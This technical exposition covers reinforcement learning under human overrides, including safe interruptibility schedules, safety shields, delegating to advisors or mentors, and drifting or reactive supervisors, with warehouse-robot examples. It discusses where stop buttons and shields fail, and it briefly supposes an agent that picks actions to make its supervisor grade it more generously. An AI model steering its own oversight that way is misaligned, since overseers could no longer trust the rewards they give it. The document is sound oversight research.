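An agent with no incentive to resist overrides can still cope badly with them. The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent sees the full state, so it can pick up from wherever the overseer leaves it. A drone with incomplete sensor data also depends on memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda et al., 2026) extends the modified-action model to such agents. During an override, the drone's neural network keeps updating its memory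 with observations from manoeuvres it did not choose. In simulations, this left less usable information about the task in memory and raised the risk of collision after the drone regained control. The best design that gave the network information about the interruptions cut collisions after an override by 74%, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights.

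## When blocked actions are never tried

Overrides leave the result of Q-learning unchanged only if the executed actions still cover every state-action pair. An overseer who always steps in at a given state breaks that condition, because an override probability of 1 multiplies the intended policy by zero and none of the agent's own choices there, including random ones, reach the environment. Langlois and Everitt therefore warn that an epsilon-greedy agent, which picks a random action some share of the time, may fail to explore when its actions are modified. Nanda and Chen's finite-time theorem has the same weakness. Their agent chooses randomly often enough to give each of its $|A|$ actions a probability of at least $\epsilon/|A|$ at every step, but a supervisor who always vetoes one action reduces that minimum to zero, however large $\epsilon$ is.

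Suppose a guard at the warehouse door turns the robot back whenever it tries to go out, and makes it sort boxes instead. The log of executed actions then contains nothing but sorting. The table entries for going out, carrying and going back in keep their starting values forever. The entry for sorting does change, but its update uses the larger of the two indoor entries, so it settles at the solution of

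$$x = 0.6 + 0.9 \max(x, c),$$

where $c$ is the number that the engineers originally put in the entry for going out. If $c = 0$, sorting settles at 6. Engineers sometimes start with high values to encourage exploration, and with $c = 20$ sorting settles at 18.6. The robot then heads for the door at every step, and the guard turns it back at every step. Only $c = 9$, a lucky guess, gives the correct 8.7. So the estimates converge, but the starting table determines what they converge to.

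### Blocks that stay

If the guard will always be there, going out isn't really an option, and 6 is the right value for sorting. The sensible target is then the best policy within the allowed actions. If $C(s)$ is the set of actions allowed in state $s$, the Q-values of that policy solve

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{b \in C(s')} Q(s',b).$$

This is the Bellman equation with a smaller set under the maximum. The contraction argument still works, and the agent only has to visit the allowed state-action pairs. But the restriction has to apply in the learning update as well as when the agent acts. The robot with 18.6 in its table went wrong because the guard blocked an action that the update still included in its maximum.

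The usual convergence claim for safety shields rests on this idea. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), engineers write a rough model of what the environment can do and a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. A program then treats the task as a game between the agent and the environment. It allows an action only if the agent can still obey the rule afterwards, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

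One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 litres, which is too high, before the valve can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

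Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary processes also converges with a shield. This holds under two conditions. First, the learner must be able to see the shield's internal state. In the tank, the agent may close the valve only if enough seconds have passed since it opened, so a learner that sees only the water level would find that the same action sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason. Second, if the shield replaces unsafe actions instead of offering a list of safe ones, it must choose replacements with probabilities that stay constant over time. A program can meet both conditions, but a human supervisor's moods change and the learner can't see their internal state, so the argument applies much better to automatic shields than to people.

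A shield can also speed up learning because it leaves fewer state-action pairs to cover. In the tank experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues found that Q-learning and Sarsa reached an optimal policy with or without the shield, but considerably sooner with it.

The choice of shield determines the target. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every state-action pair in a grid world and gives the agent a list of allowed actions at each training step. In one example, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the risk threshold the engineers choose, 0.01 or 0.001, sets how far from the lava it has to stay. A stricter threshold means a smaller set of allowed actions $C(s)$, and the best policy within that set may earn less reward.

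*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that a shield with errors can also discard actions that are both safe and optimal. The agent still converges to the best policy within the allowed set, so training looks healthy. If the guard has misread the rules and going out was fine, the robot earns 6 instead of 9, and the loss does not appear in its log.

### Blocks that end

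Often a supervisor blocks an action only while the agent is new to the task. When the block ends, the target is again $Q^*$ for the full task, and the frozen entries start to affect what the agent does. Neither robot has learned anything about the other side of the door, so each acts on its frozen value for going out. The robot with a zero keeps sorting until a random action takes it through the door, which could take a very long time if its exploration has faded by then. The robot with a 20 leaves immediately, which works out well if the block was a mistake but is dangerous if the guard was there because of a busy road.

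Alshiekh and colleagues say explicitly that their shields have to stay on. They consider two ways to score an action that the agent chose and the shield then replaced. The agent can record a penalty for the action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. Or the agent can credit the action with the reward that the safe replacement earned, but then unsafe actions look as good as safe ones and the agent has no reason to learn the difference.

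*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports experiments in which agents trained with REINFORCE lost their shield. The shield was either switched off after 1,000 episodes or phased out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents still performed better than agents that had never had a shield, because the shield had led them to a rare reward early and they had learned from it. With gradual removal, they performed about as well as agents with a permanent shield. However, the guarantee against breaking the safety rule covers only agents whose shield is still on.

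Removing the shield gradually also lets the agent collect data about the blocked actions while it still has most of the protection. When the shield applies 90% of the time, for example, one in ten of the choices it would normally block gets through.

### A stop button that sometimes fails

Orseau and Armstrong also let some blocked choices through, but their cap $\theta$ on the override probability rises over time instead of falling. They stress that $\theta$ is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not how often a human presses it. By design, the agent ignores a share $1-\theta$ of all presses.

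Their Proposition 11 gives schedules that are slow enough. Let $n$ be the number of visits to a state so far and $m$ the number of actions. The agent explores with probability $\epsilon$, and

$$\epsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}},$$

with constants $c$ and $c'$ above 0 and no greater than 1. For the agent to try a particular blocked action, it is enough that it explores, happens to pick that action out of the $m$, and escapes the override. At visit $n$ this has probability

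$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\epsilon\cdot(1-\theta) = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}.$$

These probabilities add up to infinity, as the sum of $1/n$ does, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent tries the action infinitely often with probability one. Meanwhile, exploration fades and the button becomes fully reliable in the limit, so Q-learning converges and is safely interruptible.

To illustrate how often "infinitely often" can be, take two actions and $c = c' = 1$, and suppose the overseer always blocks the action that the agent currently ranks lower. The agent then tries that action with probability $1/(2n)$ at visit $n$. In the last column, for comparison, the probability of escaping the override falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which lowers the probability of trying the action at visit $n$ to $1/(2n^{3/2})$.

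| Visits to the state | Expected tries if $1-\theta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ | Expected tries if $1-\theta = 1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| No limit | Infinite | 1.3 |

With the schedule from Proposition 11, the agent tries the blocked action about seven times in a million visits. It has a one-in-ten chance of never trying the action between visit 10,000 and visit 1,000,000.

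With the faster schedule, the expected number of tries is about 1.3 in total, however long training runs. After the first hundred visits, there is a 90% chance that the agent never tries the action again, in which case its estimate for that action stops changing, whether or not it is accurate. The theorem holds only for the slower schedule, but an engineer watching the first million visits would have trouble telling the two apart.

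The figure of $1/(2n)$ depends on the agent ranking the blocked action lower. If the agent ranks it higher, it chooses the action almost every time, so only the override prevents it, and the action is tried about 2,000 times in a million visits. The agent therefore corrects an estimate that is too high fairly soon, but one that is too low, like the robot's zero for going out, can persist almost indefinitely.

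Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the override probability could rise faster without breaking convergence. Based on the same sum, it probably can if exploration fades more slowly. With exploration of $1/\ln(n+2)$, an escape probability of $1/n$ still gives an infinite total, but the agent gets only about two tries in its first million visits.

Choosing the constants also involves a trade-off. With $c' = 1$, the button does nothing on the first visit to a state, when the agent knows least, and it still fails one time in ten on the hundredth visit. Setting $c' = 0.1$ makes the button work 90% of the time from the start, but cuts the expected tries in a million visits from seven to 0.7.

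The proposition has a second version for schedules that depend on the time step $t$ instead of the number of visits to each state. Both $\epsilon$ and $1-\theta$ then have to fall much more slowly, as $1/\log t$. To reach a remote state, the agent may need to make many choices in a row without being overridden, and the probability of this is a product of many small numbers. Powers of $1/\log t$ shrink slowly enough that the sum of these probabilities over time is still infinite. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the agent ignores about 7% of button presses at step one million.

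In its original form, the idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment explores with probability $1/t$. This would have required $\theta = 1 - 1/\log\log t$, and the agent would still ignore 38% of presses at step one million. Orseau and Armstrong call this "unsatisfyingly slow" and make the agent explore more often, so that it can use the $1/\log t$ schedule as well.

### Learning time and the rarest pair

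Results on the speed of ordinary Q-learning show how much so few tries matter, since they depend on $d_{\min}$, the frequency of the least-visited state-action pair. Ordinary Q-learning is also called asynchronous because it updates one table entry per step.

*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) proves a bound on the number of steps needed for a given accuracy. The bound grows in proportion to $1/d_{\min}$, and in general no proof can improve on that dependence. A second term covers the mixing time and hardly depends on the accuracy. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) calls $d_{\min}$ an information bottleneck. If the agent visits all pairs equally often, $1/d_{\min}$ is the number of pairs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the bound, in which $1/d_{\min}$ replaces the number of pairs that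 appears in the bound for a learner that can sample any pair at will. Chen and colleagues also explain that the older asymptotic theorems offer little guidance on how much data is needed because they hold the problem fixed and let the data grow without limit.

A warehouse robot that acts at random has a $1/d_{\min}$ of 4. If it tries one action only 7.2 times in a million steps, $1/d_{\min}$ is about 139,000, and the bound calls for roughly 35,000 times as much data. Under the schedule from Proposition 11, the share also keeps falling, so the amount of data required rises almost as fast as the data comes in. (These bounds assume a fixed behaviour policy, so here they indicate only the scale of the problem.)

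If an action's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, the agent needs about 100 tries to estimate the average reward to within 0.1. Under the schedule, the expected number of tries reaches 100 only after more than $10^{86}$ visits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so convergence is too slow to be useful.

A practical alternative is to keep both probabilities constant. If the agent explores 10% of the time and ignores 1% of button presses, it tries a blocked action on average at least once every 2,000 visits, and reaches 100 tries after about 200,000. Q-learning's estimates still converge to $Q^*$. However, the agent never becomes fully greedy and the button never becomes fully reliable, so this approach fails the formal definition of safe interruptibility, though it is probably the better choice for a robot that carries boxes.

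The overseer can also supply the missing data, but only if the neglected action is safe to try. Q-learning does not depend on who chose an action, so occasionally making the robot take the neglected action helps as much as the robot's own exploration. A hundred planned trials would provide data that the schedule can't provide in the lifetime of the universe.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose the guard blocks the door because there is a cliff outside. Trying every action infinitely often would require stepping off the cliff infinitely often, but the agent can't return after the first fall. The convergence theorems exclude this case by assuming a communicating process, in which every state can be reached from every other state.

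The definition of safe interruptibility avoids this problem by judging the agent only from its current history onwards. A robot lying at the bottom of the cliff satisfies the definition, because every policy is now worth nothing and the gap between its policy and the best one is zero. Orseau and Armstrong chose this type of criterion because ordinary convergence makes no sense where an agent can make unrecoverable mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticise such criteria because they count an agent that has ruined everything as a success, since all its remaining actions are equally good.

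They prefer to measure regret, the total reward lost compared with a reference policy that starts from the same place and chooses its own actions. By that measure, the robot's loss from the fall includes all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Without help, no algorithm can keep this kind of regret low in every environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one environment, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. If an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two, whatever algorithm it uses.

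Kosoy calls a state like the one action $b$ leads to a trap, and points out that algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. Most theory therefore assumes that there are no traps, or that the agent gets a fresh start after each episode. Neither assumption helps much with spaceships or surgery, unless a simulator reproduces every detail that matters. Knowledge of where the traps are has to come from a source other than the agent's own exploration, most obviously a person.

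### Asking an advisor

Kosoy gives the agent one extra action, which is to delegate. An advisor then makes the move, and the agent sees both the move and its result. The advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- they never take an action that destroys long-run value, so they never enter a trap;
- they take an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some fixed minimum.

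Otherwise the advisor may be bad at the task. If none of the actions is dangerous, even someone who acts at random qualifies as an advisor. An agent that always delegates to the advisor could therefore do poorly forever.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. At intervals, it picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If so, the agent goes ahead, because this advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes very small, which carries a slight risk of discarding the true one.

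Kosoy's agent learns where the traps are mainly from what the advisor avoids, whereas in safe interruptibility, Q-learning with overrides learns nothing from the overseer always stepping in at the cliff.

The result concerns an agent that looks about $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Its regret grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly as $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, $H$ = 10,000 gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. Both are small compared with $H$, so the agent does nearly as well as the best policy and rarely needs the advisor.

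However, the constants are large. With $N$ hypotheses, both bounds contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. In that case, the regret bound is larger than the greatest possible loss unless $H$ is greater than about $10^{12}$. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and someone has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

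### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues report that most other work on learning with a mentor deals only with safety. The results that do guarantee reward, such as those of Cohen and Hutter (2020) and Cohen and colleagues (2021), measure the agent's performance from wherever its earlier mistakes have left it, a criterion that the robot at the bottom of the cliff passes. Plaut and colleagues found only two earlier papers, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues (2019), that properly bound regret in environments with irreversible mistakes. Both assume a finite number of states, so given enough time the agent could ask the mentor about every one, but in the real world an agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

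Their own theorem allows infinitely many states. The agent acts for $T$ steps with no resets. At each step it may query a mentor, who shows which action they would take in the current state. The agent never observes any rewards. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $s^m_t$ are the states that the mentor would pass through alone, the regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^m_t, \pi^m(s^m_t)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

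The two sums run over different states. If the mentor reaches states where every step gives a reward of 1, and the agent reaches states where every step gives 0, the gap between the sums grows by 1 at each later step.

With infinitely many states, the agent has to apply what it learned in one state to others. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalisation. Each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and for some constant $L$, any two states $s$ and $s'$ satisfy

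$$\big\| P(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s)) - P(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s')) \big\|_{TV} \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

Suppose the agent is in $s$ and does either what the mentor would do in $s$ or what the mentor would do in $s'$. The left side is the largest difference this choice makes to the probability of any outcome. So the mentor's advice for one state is nearly right for a similar state, and gets less reliable as the states get farther apart. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk does jump at 3 mm, a good description of the state has to put those two spots far apart.

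The algorithm uses a default learner to predict the mentor's action. The agent then finds the nearest state in which it has asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If this state is further away than a threshold $\delta$, the agent asks the mentor and does what they do. Otherwise it follows the prediction. The agent also queries the mentor at about $k$ random times to train the default learner.

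The proof sets $\delta = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument goes like this. With $k$ random queries, the default learner makes about $T/k$ wrong predictions. The agent acts on a wrong prediction only near a state where the mentor did the same thing, so each of these errors does at most $L\delta$ of damage. Total damage is then about

$$\delta \cdot \frac{T}{k} = T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

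which goes to zero as $T$ grows. It has to, because a single irreversible error can cost up to $T$ steps of reward. Multiplying by $T$ gives a regret of about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of queries is of the same order. Both are sublinear, meaning that they become a vanishing share of $T$, so in the long run the agent earns almost as much per step as the mentor and hardly ever asks for help.

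"In the long run" matters here as much as it did for the stop button. As another worked illustration without constants, the share of steps with a query is about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$:

| Dimensions of the state space | Share of steps with a query, $T$ = 1 million | Steps until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

A drone's position and velocity alone have six dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting from existing data so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space.

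The theorem assumes fairly little about the mentor. The mentor follows one fixed policy and answers every query before the agent acts. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must have finite VC dimension or finite Littlestone dimension, two measures of how hard it is to learn. The mentor doesn't have to be good or even safe, because the agent is only supposed to match the mentor. If the mentor drives off the cliff, an agent that follows has no regret. Kosoy makes the stronger assumption that the advisor never makes a fatal mistake, which allows the agent to become better than its advisor.

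The assumption about similarity is harder to meet. The agent must measure exactly how far it is from the nearest state it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or have an explicit map of the state space. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

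## When oversight changes over time or follows signals the agent cannot see

Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who follows one fixed policy, but real supervisors change over time and notice things that the robot's sensors miss. The problem is mildest when a change in supervision affects only which actions the robot takes. A change that affects the rewards or transitions is more serious, because it changes the values the robot is trying to learn. The worst case is a supervisor who reacts to something the robot can't see, because the estimates can then settle on wrong values without any sign of it in the training curves.

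### When only the choice of actions changes

Suppose one supervisor calls the robot in on half of its steps outside, and the next one on only a tenth. Carrying still pays 1, and the door still leads outside. If the behaviour policy $\pi$ visits the pair $(s,a)$ with long-run frequency $d_\pi(s,a)$, Q-learning's average update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\, d_\pi(s,a)\,\big[(TQ)(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

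The frequencies depend on the supervisor, but the bracketed term does not, and it is zero for every pair only at $Q^*$. As Nanda and Chen show, all policies that keep visiting every pair therefore share the same fixed point. With Sarsa, the learned policy can change with the supervisor. Under the first supervisor, Sarsa keeps the robot inside, as before. Under the second, it sends the robot out, because its value for going out is 7.43 and its value for sorting is 7.29.

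Proving how fast Q-learning converges is harder. Q-learning updates one state-action pair per step, and consecutive pairs are related, since a robot that is outside now will probably still be outside at the next step. The visited pairs form a Markov chain that moves from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_t(a' \mid s')$. If the policy is fixed, the chain settles into its long-run frequencies, and the usual proofs rely on how quickly it does so. If $\pi_t$ changes at every step, the transition probabilities change too, which is called time-varying Markov noise, and the chain has no fixed frequencies to settle into.

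Nanda and Chen's agent mixes random exploration with a softmax, a rule that prefers actions with higher estimates but switches gradually between them:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\epsilon}{|A|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q_t(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_t(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

The parameter $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how gradual the switch is. The proof splits the noise into a part that averages zero given the past and a remainder that depends on how much the chain changes from one step to the next. A single update changes the table by an amount proportional to the step size $\alpha$, and the softmax turns that into a policy change of order $\alpha/\tau$. A small step size therefore keeps the remainder small. Up to logarithmic factors, the result is

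$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_k - Q^*\|_\infty^2 \;\le\; 3\,\|Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty^2\,(1-\alpha c)^k + O(\alpha).$$

With a suitable step size, an expected error of $\xi$ takes on the order of $1/\xi^2$ steps, as it does under a fixed policy.

The constant $c$ is less encouraging because it contains the minimum action probability $\epsilon/|A|$ raised to a power $r$, where $r$ is roughly the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. In the paper's simulation, 20 states form a ring, and only one of ten actions moves the agent to the next state. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the minimum probability is 0.01 and $r$ is at least 19, so the bound is uninformative for the first $10^{38}$ steps. Q-learning still converged in the simulation, though more slowly than under a uniformly random policy. The theorem is good evidence that a changing policy does not prevent convergence, but its bound is a poor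 guide to how long convergence takes.

### The assumption that cannot be weakened

Earlier analyses of changing policies mostly assumed that every policy visits every state at some minimum rate. Nanda and Chen give a two-state example in which this fails. The agent earns 1 by staying in the first state and nothing by going to the second, from which it always returns. If it leaves the first state with probability $p$, it spends a share $p/(1+p)$ of its time in the second. The better it learns the task, the smaller $p$ becomes, so this share can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some authors assume the minimum rate only for the policies that the algorithm produces. Nanda and Chen object that this is close to circular, because those policies depend on the learning process whose convergence is in question. A human overseer makes the problem worse, because justifying the assumption would also require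 predicting what the overseer will do.

The paper's replacement condition is that some policy connects all the states, whether or not the agent ever follows it. To show that this condition is necessary, the paper uses a process with no choices, a reward of 1 everywhere and a discount factor of 0, so every state has a value of 1. If the process can leave a state and never return, that state's entry receives only finitely many updates, or none. For some starting tables, the error in that entry then never goes away, whatever the step sizes.

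This assumption concerns the building, not the supervisor, so a warehouse with a working door satisfies it even if a guard always blocks the door. Q-learning still fails in that case.

### What an override does to the rate

The proof relies on the behaviour policy giving every action a minimum probability and depending smoothly on the current estimates. It should extend to a supervisor who overrides the agent with a fixed probability $q(s)$ below 1 in each state. The minimum action probability falls from $\epsilon/|A|$ to $(1-q)\,\epsilon/|A|$, where $q$ is the largest $q(s)$, and the policy still depends smoothly on the estimates.

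Convergence can still be much slower. In the leading term of Nanda and Chen's bound on the number of steps, the minimum probability appears to the power $-(4r+2)$. The warehouse has $r = 1$, so a supervisor who lets one in ten choices through multiplies the bound by a million. This probably exaggerates the real slowdown, because the best bounds for fixed policies grow only in proportion to $1/d_{\min}$.

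Smoothness fails when a supervisor steps in at a threshold. Suppose that once the robot's policy picks "carry" with a probability above 90%, the supervisor judges it overconfident and calls it in half the time. As the policy crosses the threshold, the share of steps outside on which the robot carries drops from 90% to 45%. An arbitrarily small change in the estimates can cause this drop, so a smaller step size doesn't shrink it, and the part of the proof that bounds the remainder fails. The supervisor could restore smoothness by increasing the overrides gradually, for example from none at 85% to half the time at 95%.

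Without a smooth policy, the learner can still converge, but a particular guarantee on its rate no longer applies. Regehr and Ayoub's theorem allows actions to be chosen in any way, and Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, list several older proofs that do too. One of these, from 2003, also gives a rate, provided the step size for each state-action pair depends on how often the agent has visited it. Liu and colleagues prove their own rate for table-based Q-learning with step sizes that shrink over time, so that the error goes to zero instead of levelling off, but this result also requires a smooth policy. In Nanda and Chen's simulation, an agent that jumped abruptly to whichever action looked best, and explored 10% of the time, still converged. It stopped converging only when they removed the exploration as well, so keeping a minimum probability for every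 action matters more than keeping the policy smooth.

### When the grader's standards drift

If a grader gives carrying a grade of 1 in January and 0.5 in June, the step sizes that guarantee convergence make the agent slow to adjust. Steps of $1/n$ produce a running average that weights all grades equally, so after a million grades of 1 and another million of 0.5, the estimate is 0.75. A constant step size of 0.1 halves the gap to the new grade in about seven updates, but noise in the grades keeps the estimate fluctuating.

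Theory for changing tasks therefore replaces convergence with dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with a policy that is the best one for the task as it currently stands. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define it over $T$ steps without discounting:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\{\rho^*_t - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t,a_t)]\big\},$$

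where $\rho^*_t$ is the highest long-run average reward that anyone could earn if the rewards and transitions of time $t$ stayed as they are. The bound depends on a variation budget, which limits the total amount of change:

$$B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\big|, \qquad B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\|P_{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a)-P_t(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1.$$

A slide from 1 to 0.5 uses up 0.5 of the reward budget, whether it happens overnight or over six months.

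The algorithm learns from a sliding window of recent data and plans optimistically, using the most favourable model consistent with that window. Forgetting old data causes a problem that doesn't arise when there is only one state. If the window contains few attempts at a route, crossing it in the estimated process can appear to take about as many steps as the window is long, even when the real route is short. Cheung and colleagues correct for this by also allowing transition probabilities somewhat more favourable than the data support. Ignoring factors for the size of the problem, the regret is then of order $(B_r+B_p)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$, and a second version of the algorithm achieves this without knowing the budgets.

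Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, improve on this with a method that wraps around an existing learner. It runs copies of the learner scheduled for different lengths of time and always follows the copy with the shortest schedule. Short runs catch large changes quickly, long runs catch slow drift, and the method starts afresh when it detects a change. With $L-1$ changes of total size $\Delta$, the regret is of order

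$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\;\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}\,\big\},$$

which no algorithm can improve on in general, even if it knows $L$ and $\Delta$. For tasks that never restart, the result requires an upper limit on the time needed to get from one state to another. Without it, the method pays an extra $T^{3/4}$.

To see what this means for a grader, take a million rounds and ignore constants:

| How the standard for carrying changes | Loss per round | As $T$ grows |
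|---|---|---|
| Three sudden changes in total | 0.002 | Goes to zero |
| One slow slide from 1 to 0.5 | 0.009 | Goes to zero |
| A switch between 1 and 0.5 every 1,000 rounds | 0.03 | Stays at 0.03 |

In the last row, two graders alternate shifts. The number of changes grows in proportion to $T$, so the guaranteed loss per round never shrinks, however long training lasts. The guarantee works for an organisation that revises its standards now and then, but not for permanent disagreement among its staff. (If the robot could see who was on shift, the shift would be part of the state, and the task would not be changing at all.)

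Another way to adapt Q-learning is to restart it on a schedule. For a problem as small as the warehouse, with a million steps and a total change of 0.5, the formula in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) gives about 40 restarts. The formula requires the total amount of change, which nobody knows in advance, so the paper adds a second layer that learns the schedule.

### When the overseer responds to the learner

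All these bounds assume that the changes do not depend on the agent. Cheung and colleagues state that rewards and transitions vary independently of the policy, and in Wei and Luo's model the environment fixes every round's reward function before learning starts. An overseer who reacts to what the agent has learned violates both assumptions.

Suppose a robot can work at shelf A or shelf B, and a supervisor inspects whichever shelf it uses more. Work at the inspected shelf earns 0.4 because the supervisor finds faults, and work at the other earns 0.8. A robot that retrains on last week's grades moves to the other shelf, and the supervisor follows. Each retraining changes both rewards by 0.4, so the total variation grows in proportion to the number of retrainings, and the robot's own learning uses up the budget that was supposed to limit how much the rewards change.

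Dynamic regret is also not a sensible measure here. In every round, the best policy for the current grades would earn 0.8, but no policy can earn that because the supervisor goes wherever the robot goes. The robot can earn at most 0.6, by choosing at random, so every policy, including the best one available, has a dynamic regret of at least 0.2 per round.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of problem, in which deploying a policy $\pi$ produces a decision process $M(\pi)$ with its own rewards and transitions. They give cooperation between people and AI systems as a standard example. Writing $V_{M}(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in process $M$, they distinguish two targets:

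$$\text{stable: } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{M(\pi)}(\pi'), \qquad \text{optimal: } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{M(\pi')}(\pi').$$

A stable policy is the best response to the conditions it creates, so retraining leaves it unchanged, whereas a performatively optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward once everyone has reacted to it.

In their example, an agent picks action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. The reward is $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$ for $b$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Always picking $b$ is stable and gives a reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. Picking $a$ with probability $\tfrac14$ gives the maximum average reward, $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$. The reward for $a$ is then lower than the reward for $b$, but picking $a$ some of the time raises the reward for $b$.

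*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stable policies, which yield less reward. That criticism is fair for a recommendation system with harmless side effects. But if the rewards come from a supervisor, an agent that picks $a$ to make the supervisor reward $b$ more generously is influencing its own oversight. A stable policy treats the supervisor's behaviour as given, which seems safer, and the $\epsilon/8$ loss in reward seems acceptable.

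Retraining reaches a stable policy only under strong conditions. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its discounted visits $d$ to each state-action pair, and assume that the rewards change by at most $\epsilon_r$ times the change in $d$, and the transitions by at most $\epsilon_p$ times that change. The supervisor who switches shelves violates this at the point where the robot's preference changes sides. They also subtract a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2$ from the reward, which spreads the visits more evenly, and prove convergence if

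$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. For the warehouse, with two states, $\gamma = 0.9$, a grader who reacts very weakly ($\epsilon_r = 0.01$) and fixed transitions, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 6,800. The penalty is then at least 85,000, against a total reward of at most 10. The theorem does guarantee convergence, but for a robot that all but ignores its reward. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty.

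Supervisors also usually need time to react. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models environments that depend on both the policy and the previous environment, as when users of a chatbot gradually adapt to it. One of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining. For example, if a supervisor's habits move half the remaining distance to their new level each week, the first week's data describe a supervisor who is only half adapted, but after four weeks the supervisor is 94% adapted.

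### Stability without smooth reactions

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption that the environment reacts smoothly to the policy. The learner deploys a mixture of policies. It draws one at random at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

The two shelves show why this helps. No single policy is stable there, because whichever shelf the robot prefers is the worse one. If the robot instead alternates between a policy that chooses A 51% of the time and one that chooses A 49% of the time, it earns 0.596 on average. Always choosing A under the same inspections would have earned 0.6, only 0.004 more, and this gain shrinks as both policies approach 50%.

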